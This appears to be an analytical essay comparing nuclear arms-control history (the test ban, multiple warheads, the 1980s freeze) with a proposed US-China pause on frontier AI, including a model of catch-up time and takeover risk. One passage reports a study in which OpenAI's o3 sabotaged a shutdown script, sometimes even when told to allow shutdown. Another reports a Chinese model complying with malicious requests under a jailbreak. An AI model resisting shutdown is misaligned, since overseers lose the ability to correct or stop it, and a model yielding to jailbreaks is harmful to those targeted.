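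Mistry finds a similar pattern in the 1960s. Nehru, secure in office, signed the partial test ban in 1963, a year after China's army had routed India's. His politically weaker successors accelerated the nuclear programme and stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But China exploded its first bomb in 1964, so the threat grew as India's governments weakened, and it is unclear how much each contributed to the change in policy. The comparison between 1994 and 1996 is better evidence, because Mistry judges that India's security worries were about equally low in both years.

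Security did matter to some opponents of signing. A 1996 commentary published by the Acronym Institute summarised the hawks' case that India lay between China and Pakistan and must not freeze a weapons programme that was still embryonic. But in March 1996 Indian diplomats were still saying that India did not need nuclear weapons for its security, and they linked the treaty to national security only in June. According to Mistry, even then the Indian press took little interest in the threat from either neighbour. Public anger was strongest over sovereignty and Article XIV, and at the United Nations India vowed never to sign "this unequal Treaty, not now, not later".

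Status and electoral politics thus help explain why the government refused so absolutely, but the technology gap better explains why it wanted to keep the option. In December 1995 *The New York Times* reported that India was preparing a test. The government denied it, but Mistry confirms activity at the old test site and thinks the threat of sanctions was one reason no explosion followed.

### The treaty since 1998

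India has not signed the treaty, but it has not tested again and has benefited from that restraint. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, exempted India from the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. India had restated its voluntary moratorium on testing the day before. Under American law, another Indian test would end the nuclear cooperation that came with the exemption. India thus accepted in practice most of what it had rejected in 1996, once it had its own test data and could get reactor fuel and technology in return. Some Indian scientists thought it had stopped testing too soon. K. Santhanam, who helped run the 1998 tests, said in 2009 that the thermonuclear device had fallen short of its designed yield and that India needed more tests.

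The treaty has never taken effect. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999, and the United Nations (1999) noted that this put Russian and Chinese ratification in doubt. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. After that, nine of the 44 states whose ratification is required had not ratified. Even so, North Korea is the only state to have openly exploded a nuclear device since India and Pakistan did in 1998.

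The restraint is now under strain. In late 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*) noted that the order went to the wrong department, since the Department of Energy does the testing, and that officials' later statements did not make clear whether Trump meant explosive tests. Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In the autumn of 2026 American scientists blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect a "decoupled" test, one that a state muffles by setting it off in a large underground space. The United States suspects China of such tests (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up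 A Tunnel Conventionally*).

The experts in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) advised against resuming full tests because other states would follow and could catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States has 1,030 tests on record and has much less to learn from another explosion than China does. Ghose made a similar point in 1996, but the Americans gave it as a reason to keep the ban.

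A ban on large new AI training runs would favour the leader in a similar way. American companies would keep their trained models, their data and the results of past experiments, and could keep improving the models by methods that need less computing power, such as further training on their own output. China could then make Ghose's complaint and demand that the limit also cover research on existing models, which inspectors would probably find as hard to check as subcritical tests. Or it could ask to finish certain training runs first, as France and China finished their tests, although a known starting date would encourage both sides to rush. The comparison is weakest on how much capability is enough. China could deter an attack with far fewer tests than the United States had made, so it could accept remaining behind. Nobody has yet identified a level of AI capability at which a follower could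 accept the same position.

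## What a leader gains and loses by stopping

The trailing state worries that a limit will keep it in second place, while the leader worries that the trailing state will catch up during the limit. The leader's risk depends on how long catching up would take if the leader stopped. That may be longer than the current lead, because the trailing state makes much of its progress by learning from the leader, and would have less and less to learn once the leader stopped.

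### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The economist Li Gan modeled this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026). In the model, the follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at a steady speed, a. Diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, closes a fixed share, d, of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes a lot while the gap is wide and almost nothing once the gap has nearly closed.

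If the gap is G, it shrinks by a + dG a month while the leader stands still. Starting from a gap of G₀, it reaches zero after

T* = (1/d) ln(1 + u), where u = dG₀/a.

Here ln is the natural logarithm and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. A follower that had been keeping pace until then was moving at a + dG₀, so the lead was G₀/(a + dG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u, which equals 1 when the follower learns nothing from the leader and rises with u. In this simple version, a halted leader stays ahead for at least as long as its lead, and for longer if the follower learns from it.

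Gan took the figures for the lead and the catch-up time from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation from August 2026, puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time give a ratio of 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80 per cent, of the follower's progress and closes roughly 13 per cent of the gap each month.

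Measured in months of progress at the follower's earlier speed, the gap is 6 when the leader stops, 3.5 after three months, 1.9 after six, 0.7 after nine, and zero after a year. The follower slows as it catches up, closing 2.5 months of the gap in the first quarter of the year and only 0.7 in the last.

The 80 per cent figure is inferred from the two estimates and is sensitive to them. If the lead is four months and catching up still takes 12, diffusion must account for 94 per cent of Chinese progress, but if the lead is eight months, the share falls to 58 per cent. Gan also built a fuller version of the model, in which computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, and chose its starting values to reproduce the 12 months. The model therefore shows why a year is plausible, but it is not independent evidence that China would need one.

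A leader can also slow down without stopping. The follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because diffusion disappears when the two are level. In the six-month example, if the leader halved its speed, the gap would shrink from six months' worth of progress and settle at about 2.2 months' worth. But if the leader later had to halt, the follower could catch up in under seven months. In Gan's fuller version, a leader can stay in front using only 0.86 per cent of its compute for capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed, but it would have almost no time to react if anything went wrong.

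### What the time is worth

The value of a pause depends on what the leader does with it. In Gan's model the leader, at full speed, takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. During that period an AI system may cause a catastrophe or escape human control. The danger comes both from having powerful systems in use and from training stronger ones that nobody yet understands, and safety research reduces both at every later stage. The model gives these probabilities of a catastrophe from either country's systems:

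| Course of action | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and uses all its compute to serve customers | 71% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% |

A pause in which companies only serve customers resembles the AI Futures Project's simplest emergency measure, which would require companies to spend all their compute running existing models for outside users. They would keep earning revenue, but the project offers the measure only as a stopgap. According to Gan's figures, it would achieve little without safety research.

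In the first year, an agreement improves on a unilateral pause by only two percentage points, because the leader finishes first in either case. Under the model's assumptions, the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. The agreement matters more from the second year, because a leader pausing alone would lose its lead after 12 months. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing alone, but years and potentially decades through an agreement.

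These probabilities follow from assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The AI Futures Project gave, as an example, a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover at full speed and about 40 per cent under strict regulation. Gan used the first figure to set the level of danger and the second to set how fast safety research reduces it, assuming that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to 40 per cent. A large benefit from pausing is therefore partly built into the model. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the risk from a race between the two countries falls from 80 per cent to 28. If the dangerous period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the risk under a unilateral pause rises from 29 per cent to 49.

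The results depend even more on the assumption that the danger ends once one side finishes. If the follower instead carries on until it has built equally powerful systems, with weaker safety research, the risk is 99 per cent in a race, 94 per cent after the leader pauses for 12 months, and still 79 per cent after a joint pause of 24 months. A leader that expects this would gain little from stopping alone, and would need a deal that also improves the follower's safety work.

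The way a leader slows down also affects the result. For the long term, the AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the risk each company may take per month. In Gan's simulation, such a cap lowers the danger from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 per cent if there is no rival, but raises the total danger from 80 to 97 per cent if the follower is racing. The cap delays the leader most near the end, when the systems are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. The AI Futures Project would loosen the cap if China accelerated, whereas Gan's simulation holds it constant, so the result is stronger evidence against a rigid cap than against the proposal.

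Policy could extend the longest safe pause beyond 12 months. Halving diffusion would extend it to about 15 months and lower the risk from 29 to 18 per cent. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter would extend it to 13.5 months and lower the risk to 24 per cent. Diffusion roughly represents what better security could prevent, and the follower's research speed roughly represents what chip controls could reduce, but Gan did not estimate what either policy would cost or whether it could achieve these reductions.

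### Why a leader might want a deal

In Gan's race, the leader's own systems account for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk. A government that believed anything like this would have reason to stop its own laboratories whatever China did, and some people inside those laboratories share the fear. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models. He explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had sped up drastically since the summer and that work on preventing the risks needed time to keep up. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and the industry, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026).

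A leader may also want a deal because it expects to lose its advantage anyway. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from other states' intelligence services, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might have the same systems soon afterwards. It suggests that slowing capabilities while hurrying to improve security could produce a larger lead when it matters most. A leader that waits until the follower has caught up also has less to offer in a deal. The United States missed a chance to negotiate from a lead when it was ahead in missiles with multiple warheads and did not ban them.

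It is uncertain whether the American advantage will shrink. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures suggest that the gap in compute will widen, but model rankings cited by Chinese researchers suggest that the two countries' best systems are close. A leader that gives more weight to the compute gap will be less eager to trade restraint for concessions now.

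An agreement might also limit what third parties such as criminals can do with AI, which a lead cannot. Chinese laboratories often publish the full parameters of their models, and anyone who downloads such a model can strip out its safeguards. In one American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Even if an American laboratory were two years ahead, criminals could still use last year's Chinese model. If China also kept to a limit, its companies would have no models beyond that limit to release.

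### The case for keeping the lead

In May 2026, four months before Amodei's call to slow down, Anthropic made the fullest argument for staying ahead. Its *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In the first, Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and American systems have a growing lead of 12 to 24 months. In the second, Washington does neither, and Chinese models are only months behind. Anthropic wants the first because it expects whoever builds the strongest AI to shape the rules for it, and fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use it for repression, cyberattacks and military advantage. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Claude Mythos first, the party could have used it to find and exploit weaknesses in American infrastructure.

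Anthropic also argues that a large lead would help safety, because in a close race companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It expects talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage, and warns that the chance to gain that advantage may not last long.

The catch-up formula supports part of this. A leader that stops stays ahead for at least as long as its lead, so a lead of 12 to 24 months would allow a pause of at least that length. But the leader benefits only if it eventually pauses, and a country that has been told for two years that its lead protects it may find that hard. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees in *The Race to What?* (2026), a reply to Amodei's September essay, that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He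 asks which capabilities the lead is meant to cover, how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He adds that nobody should assume the United States would still control any AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant.

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg oppose any agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They argue that China would want one because it is behind in models and chips and would benefit from slowing everyone else down. They also argue that China intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies obey the treaty. They compare the likely result with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record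 on arms control. Inspectors could not prevent cheating, in their view, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They want the United States to deny its rivals chips, chipmaking tools and talent, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

The first reason depends heavily on the second. If both countries kept to a freeze, the follower would stay behind, and the leader would lose only the further lead it might have gained. If China cheated, it could catch up in about a year by Gan's figures, so the outcome depends on whether the United States would notice in time. Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can tell a harmless model from a harmful one by counting it. But a limit on training would require inspectors to check how data centres use their compute, and the strict export controls that Dodge and Hochberg want would also require Washington to track chips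 and cloud access around the world. China's record is also better than they suggest, because it has not openly tested a nuclear weapon since signing the test ban.

Dodge and Hochberg also cite an experiment that weakens their advice to go faster. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, found that in 79 of 100 runs OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. When researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven of 100 runs. Dodge and Hochberg describe such systems as developing "a mind of their own", but expect a better AI to be the best defence against a sophisticated one. If the leader's own systems are the danger, building them faster could increase that danger.

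President Trump dismissed the calls to slow down on 14 September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay from late 2025, argues against the claim that any safety rule endangers the lead. It estimates that the rules then under debate, mainly on disclosure and testing, would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. That would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8 times, whereas large exports of advanced chips could cut it to about two. The comparison is fair for disclosure rules but doesn't cover a pause, which would set the leader back far more. The essay notes that most advocates of a pause want a mutual one.

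### Amodei's later position

Amodei argued for a slowdown without giving up the lead. His September essay also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The next day he told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too. *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the state-backed Global Times saw the essay as an attempt to hold China back and warned that excluding China from AI development would raise the risk of losing control of the technology.

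Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. At the end of that month, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. The AI Futures Project had suggested a delay of perhaps nine months for the same purpose. Two weeks is a small part of the year that a leader might have if it stopped.

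On 6 December Amodei said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China (Betz 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he rated the chance of China joining as "very low" but thought it worth trying, and that he expected a global pause to give safety researchers at least another year or two.

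Amodei thought another route was more realistic. Democracies would adopt their own safety controls and constrain China through security and export measures, while China limited its AI because it feared the technology could threaten the party's rule. This would require no signed agreement, but neither the United States nor China would have any assurance about what the other was doing. The United States would be relying on China to slow down for its own reasons while American policy gave China a strong reason to catch up.

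## The failure to ban multiple warheads while the United States led

From 1968 to 1973 the United States was the only country testing MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several nuclear warheads and aim each at a different target. American arms control officials wanted to give up that lead in exchange for a ban that applied to both countries. President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, preferred to keep the lead, and within a few years the Soviet Union was putting MIRVs on larger missiles than the American ones.

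### What several warheads do to a first strike

When each missile carried only one warhead, a country that attacked an enemy's missiles in their silos would use up more missiles than it destroyed, because some warheads would miss.

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, and the attacker aims two warheads at each silo. Each pair has a 96 per cent chance of destroying its silo.

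| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Silos destroyed | Attacker's missiles left | Defender's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 480 | 0 | 520 |
| 3 | 667 | 960 | 333 | 40 |
| 8 | 250 | 960 | 750 | 40 |

If a missile carries m warheads, each with a chance p of destroying a silo, and the attacker aims k warheads at each silo, one missile destroys (m/k)(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) silos on average. With one warhead per missile, this average can't exceed p, so the attacker always uses more missiles than it destroys. With eight warheads per missile, two aimed at each silo, and p at 0.8, the average is 3.84.

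A silo holding eight warheads is a better target than a silo holding one, so in a crisis both sides have a reason to fire first. This applies less to missiles on submarines, which an attacker cannot easily find.

### The American head start

President Lyndon Johnson approved the American multiple-warhead programme in January 1965. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on declassified files, gives two official reasons. Extra warheads could overwhelm the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences that Washington expected the Soviet Union to build, and they were a cheap way to add firepower to a fixed number of missiles. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara opposed the programme because he expected the Soviet Union to copy it.

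The first MIRV test took place on 16 August 1968. Johnson had hoped to open arms talks that autumn, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that month prevented them. By June 1969, under Nixon, the military had flown seven tests on Minuteman, its main land-based missile, and had scheduled 21 more for the following year.

A ban on multiple warheads had to come before either side finished testing them, because flight tests were the easiest activity to monitor. Satellites and radar could observe the tests, but they could not count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone.

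Gerard Smith directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American team at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In May 1969 he proposed "Stop Where We Are", a plan to freeze missile launchers and ban both MIRVs and ABM defences. He warned the National Security Council that by leaving some weapons out of an agreement "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon forbade him to propose the plan to the Soviet Union.

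On 9 April 1970 the Senate debated a resolution by two Republicans, John Sherman Cooper and Edward Brooke, that called for the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend the testing and deployment of new strategic weapons. According to the Congressional Record (1970), the Democratic leadership also supported it. The Senate adopted it by 72 votes to 6, but it did not bind the president.

### The two offers of April 1970

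The talks opened in Vienna a week later. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* (1970) had called for four possible American positions, only one of which banned MIRVs. The delegation presented that one first, then another that permitted MIRVs and cut launchers by 100 a year.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
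| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |
| What the United States could still do | Build and store a design it had already tested | Test, but not build |
| What the Soviet Union could still do | Build, but only untested designs | Test until it had a working design |

Each government proposed to ban what its rival needed to do next. The United States proposed a ban on testing MIRVs, which would have kept the Soviet Union from developing a reliable design but let the United States stockpile MIRVs and put them on its missiles quickly if the agreement collapsed. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on producing them, which would have let its engineers catch up in testing while the United States could not build the weapon it had already tested. Satellites could not have confirmed that either country's factories were not producing MIRVs.

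Washington's further conditions included inspections of Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites, limits on upgrading those missiles, and the dismantling of early-warning radars, according to the arms control analyst Michael Krepon's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009).

The two offers could have been combined into a ban on testing, production and deployment. A former member of the American delegation told the broadcaster WGBH that the team had asked Washington for permission to add production to its own proposal while keeping the inspections, and that the White House refused. In December 1970 an advisory committee under John McCloy suggested adding a ban on flight tests to the Soviet offer. The committee observed that the United States had never proposed a test ban without on-site inspection, according to a State Department memo in the National Security Archive.

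By then the chance of a ban was smaller. The US Air Force had begun deploying Minuteman III missiles, each with three warheads, in June 1970, and the main series of tests ended that summer. Kieninger thinks Moscow would no longer have accepted a test ban alone, though it might have accepted a complete ban.

### Why there was no ban

The American military badly wanted MIRVs. The United States had stopped adding land-based missiles at 1,054, while the Soviet Union was deploying 200 to 300 new missiles a year on land and at sea. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of official talking points, says that MIRV was the only American programme then under way. That gave the government a reason not to give it up. The same notes say that the Soviet Union was developing missiles that scattered several warheads around a single target, which some officials saw as a step towards MIRVs.

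Soviet missile defence is a less convincing explanation. It was a reasonable motive in 1965, but in April 1970 the Soviet delegation quickly accepted an American proposal to limit ABM defences to the two capitals. A defence that small would have been easy to overwhelm without MIRVs. In July, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard, who wanted MIRVs anyway, wrote to Kissinger that the administration would find it easier to defend them before Congress if the Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow.

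The Soviet offer was hard to verify because only inspectors inside factories could have checked a ban on production. But that difficulty does not explain the American demand for inspections. The State Department, McCloy's committee and Kissinger's scientific advisers all thought that the United States could monitor a MIRV ban without inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, disagreed and did not want to trust "an unpredictable adversary".

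The dispute also divided the government, with most support for a ban coming from the State Department and Smith's agency. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memo written a month before the Vienna talks, Spiers (1970) judged that a MIRV ban with very low ABM levels would best serve American security, but recommended seeking a more limited agreement first and keeping the ban as an option. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird accepted in June 1969 that a ban was in the American interest but had turned against it by September. Nixon, bored by the technical details, let Kissinger choose the negotiating position.

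These divisions mattered more because Nixon did not want a ban. In October 1969 he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue on which he wanted to hold the line. When the CIA found early signs of a Soviet MIRV programme in June 1969, Kissinger called them a "massive problem" because they strengthened the case for a ban he was trying to prevent. In his memoirs he wrote that the Vienna proposal would let the administration appear to have favoured comprehensive limits. Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger designed the proposal to satisfy Congress and to fail in Vienna, and the evidence for this is strong.

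Evidence about Soviet intentions is much thinner. Kissinger later claimed that Moscow had ignored American hints about a ban. But Nixon had not allowed his delegation to raise the subject at the exploratory talks in Helsinki in late 1969. The former delegate told WGBH that senior Soviet officials thought their government would have accepted a test ban, even though the United States had tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not. These were private opinions, and nobody checked them by making a proposal. The Soviet offer was also self-serving. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled Kissinger joking that it was clever of Moscow to suggest banning something that only the Americans had.

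### The lead disappears

The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers, at a higher total for the Soviet Union, but did not limit warheads. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, calculated that the permitted American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on the Soviet side. In June Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last throughout the five-year agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. He said the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage.

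The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. In April 1973, Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* gave Nixon three options for limiting them. One would have stopped all further MIRV deployment, leaving the Soviet Union with none, and another would have applied only to land-based missiles. In May, Kissinger proposed a freeze on land-based MIRVs to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who flatly rejected it. In private, Kissinger called the American position on MIRVs "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

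By 1974 the United States had little left to trade. Kissinger considered giving up the B-1 bomber or the Trident submarine to obtain Soviet restraint on MIRVs. According to Kissinger's account in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Brezhnev offered in March 1974 to let the United States have 1,100 MIRVed missiles and the Soviet Union 1,000. Washington thought a margin of 100 was too small. In November Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford settled on 1,320 each. Kissinger later admitted, also in Time, that the Soviet force had since passed the 1,000 missiles he had found intolerable.

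According to Arms Control Wonk, Kissinger told reporters on 3 December 1974, soon after that summit, that he regretted not having considered "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully when the talks began. He had been warned in June 1969, when Laurence Lynn, a member of his staff, passed on the arms control agency's forecast that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on its largest missile, the SS-9. Four hundred SS-9s would then carry 3,200 warheads, enough to aim three at each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos. If each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, about eight Minutemen would survive. At 50 per cent, about 125 would. Without MIRVs, the same 400 missiles could have attacked at most 400 silos.

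Kissinger sent Nixon his own memo on the danger on 13 July 1970. The State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, a list of declassified papers, describes a forecast from that month, probably the same document. An aide, Winston Lord, found it so negative that he wondered why the United States would want a SALT agreement at all. Nixon called it "a very thoughtful paper" and suggested limiting its circulation.

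### Whether the United States was worse off

The forecast proved roughly right. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, the successor to the SS-9, with up to ten warheads each, or about 3,000 in all. It also had hundreds of smaller SS-17s, with up to four warheads each, and SS-19s, with up to six. In the mid-1980s about 1,400 Soviet land-based missiles carried some 6,400 warheads, while about 1,000 American ones carried some 2,100. The United States had led in the technology of separating and aiming warheads, but Soviet missiles could lift much more weight, so the Soviet Union gained more on land once it acquired the technology. William Hyland, who had served on Kissinger's staff, later judged that the decision had changed strategic relations "to the detriment of American security".

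Kissinger himself told senators in 1979 that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. On this reading, the United States gave up a permanent advantage for a temporary one. A ban in 1970 would have left it as the only country with a tested MIRV and limited the Soviet Union's large missiles to one warhead each.

Evidence for the opposing reading includes the MIRVs that the United States put on its submarine missiles from 1971, which gave it thousands of warheads that a Soviet attack on silos could not reach. It had more strategic warheads than the Soviet Union throughout the 1970s. The threat to its silos was also probably smaller than it appeared. Some American intelligence projections were as high as 14,000 Soviet warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, more than double the real number. Pavel Podvig's research note *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008)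 used Soviet records to argue that the missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy the Minuteman force.

Even so, the case for a ban is stronger. Podvig's evidence shows that the United States overestimated the danger, but Washington did not know that at the time, and it spent years and a great deal of money looking for a safer way to base its land missiles. The submarine warheads were a gain, though the United States would have needed fewer of them if the Soviet Union had been unable to multiply its own. The White House chose not to find out whether Moscow would have signed, and that remains the largest uncertainty.

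### START II

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin agreed to ban MIRVs on land-based missiles when they signed START II in January 1993, almost 23 years after the offers in Vienna. The treaty allowed MIRVs on submarine missiles, which suited the United States because it kept most of its missile warheads at sea, while Russia kept most of its own on land. Russian critics objected that their country would have to scrap the core of its force and then pay for hundreds of new single-warhead missiles to reach the total the treaty allowed.

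The US Senate approved START II in January 1996. The Russian parliament did not approve it until April 2000, and then only on the condition that the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences survived. The United States left that treaty on 13 June 2002. Russia declared the next day that START II no longer bound it, and the ban never took effect. The United States nevertheless cut its Minuteman IIIs to one warhead each, finishing in 2014. Russia continued to build land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

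The United States first tested MIRVs about five years before the Soviet Union and deployed them about four years before. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need only one year to catch up with a United States that had halted AI development. The Soviet Union's heavier missiles made losing the MIRV lead more harmful to the United States, and an AI leader would need to know whether its follower has a similar advantage. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, which would limit how widely it could use a new capability at first. But it has more factories, industrial robots and electricity, and if those became the main constraint on using advanced AI, China could gain more than the United States from the same technology.

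## The nuclear freeze debate and the charge of locking in disadvantage

By 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union both had MIRVs, and each was building warheads accurate enough to destroy the other's missiles in their silos. That year Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that both countries freeze their nuclear arsenals. Her proposal won referendums across the United States and, in 1983, a vote in the House of Representatives. President Ronald Reagan opposed it because he thought that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would keep it there.

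### What Forsberg asked for

In 1979 some American peace groups wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt if it applied to both countries. She wanted a goal that was "simple, effective and bilateral", she said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

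Randall Forsberg's *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* of April 1980 proposed a mutual and verifiable freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and the missiles and new aircraft that carry them. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* summarises the details she added later. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would make more plutonium or enriched uranium for weapons, assemble warheads, or test, build or deploy new missiles. Each could repair its weapons, replace worn-out ones with the same model, and build new submarines to carry existing types of missile.

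The three bans supported one another. Without tests, neither side could improve its weapons much. Without production, neither could store weapons and deploy them quickly if the agreement collapsed, a possibility that the American offer in Vienna in 1970 had left open. Supporters also argued that a complete halt would be easier to check than a partial one, because any sign of production would point to a violation. In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, however, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) thought the United States could readily monitor deployment and full missile tests but would have difficulty monitoring production.

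### The votes

Voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved the freeze proposal in November 1980. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a resolution for a mutual freeze followed by reductions. In a poll that April, 74 per cent of Americans supported a verifiable freeze by both countries and 18 per cent opposed one.

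On 5 August the House debated a similar resolution and voted 204 to 202 to replace it with a text that Reagan supported, which called for cuts to equal levels, followed by a freeze. In November voters approved freeze measures on 25 of the 28 state and local ballots where they appeared.

The next House passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but only after opponents had attached many amendments. Papers Past's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports that one of them would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a period the negotiators would set. But the House had refused, by 226 votes to 195, to exempt Reagan's new MX missile and B-1 bomber (Papers Past's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*). Both camps claimed victory. The resolution did not bind the president, and in October the Senate set aside a freeze amendment by 58 votes to 40.

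### Reagan's objection

At a news conference on 31 March 1982, Reagan said that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority" and that a freeze would be disadvantageous and even dangerous (Reagan Library, 1982). In a radio address that April, he said a freeze would be fine "if we were equal in strategic capability. We're not" (Reagan Library, 1982).

Reagan gave his numbers in a televised address on 22 November, which the Reagan Library reprints. He said the Soviet Union had a third more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States, which had stopped adding to its own in 1965. The Soviets had put 60 new missile submarines to sea in 15 years, while the United States had commissioned none until 1981. They were building 30 Backfire bombers a year, while many American B-52s were older than the pilots who flew them. They also had 600 land-based intermediate-range missiles,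 and the United States had none.

The age of the weapons mattered as much as their number. A freeze would have come just after a round of Soviet weapons replacement and just before an American one. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) counted at least 19 new or upgraded Soviet strategic missiles since 1971, compared with three American ones. Lowenthal and Freedman, who took no side, agreed that ageing would be a bigger problem for American forces, and that a freeze would make each side's existing advantages more permanent.

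Reagan also argued that a country that is ahead has no reason to accept cuts. In a March 1983 speech to a convention of evangelical Christians, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he said a freeze "would reward the Soviet Union" for its military buildup and end any incentive to negotiate seriously. His best evidence was that Moscow had discussed reducing its intermediate-range missiles only after NATO decided to deploy some of its own. Later events support him on this point, since the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate those missiles, four years after the NATO deployment began.

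Reagan preferred a proposal by Senators Henry Jackson, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced levels". According to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*, their proposal would not have restrained new weapons until the two countries had agreed on the cuts. The United States could have continued its programmes in the meantime, but so could the Soviet Union.

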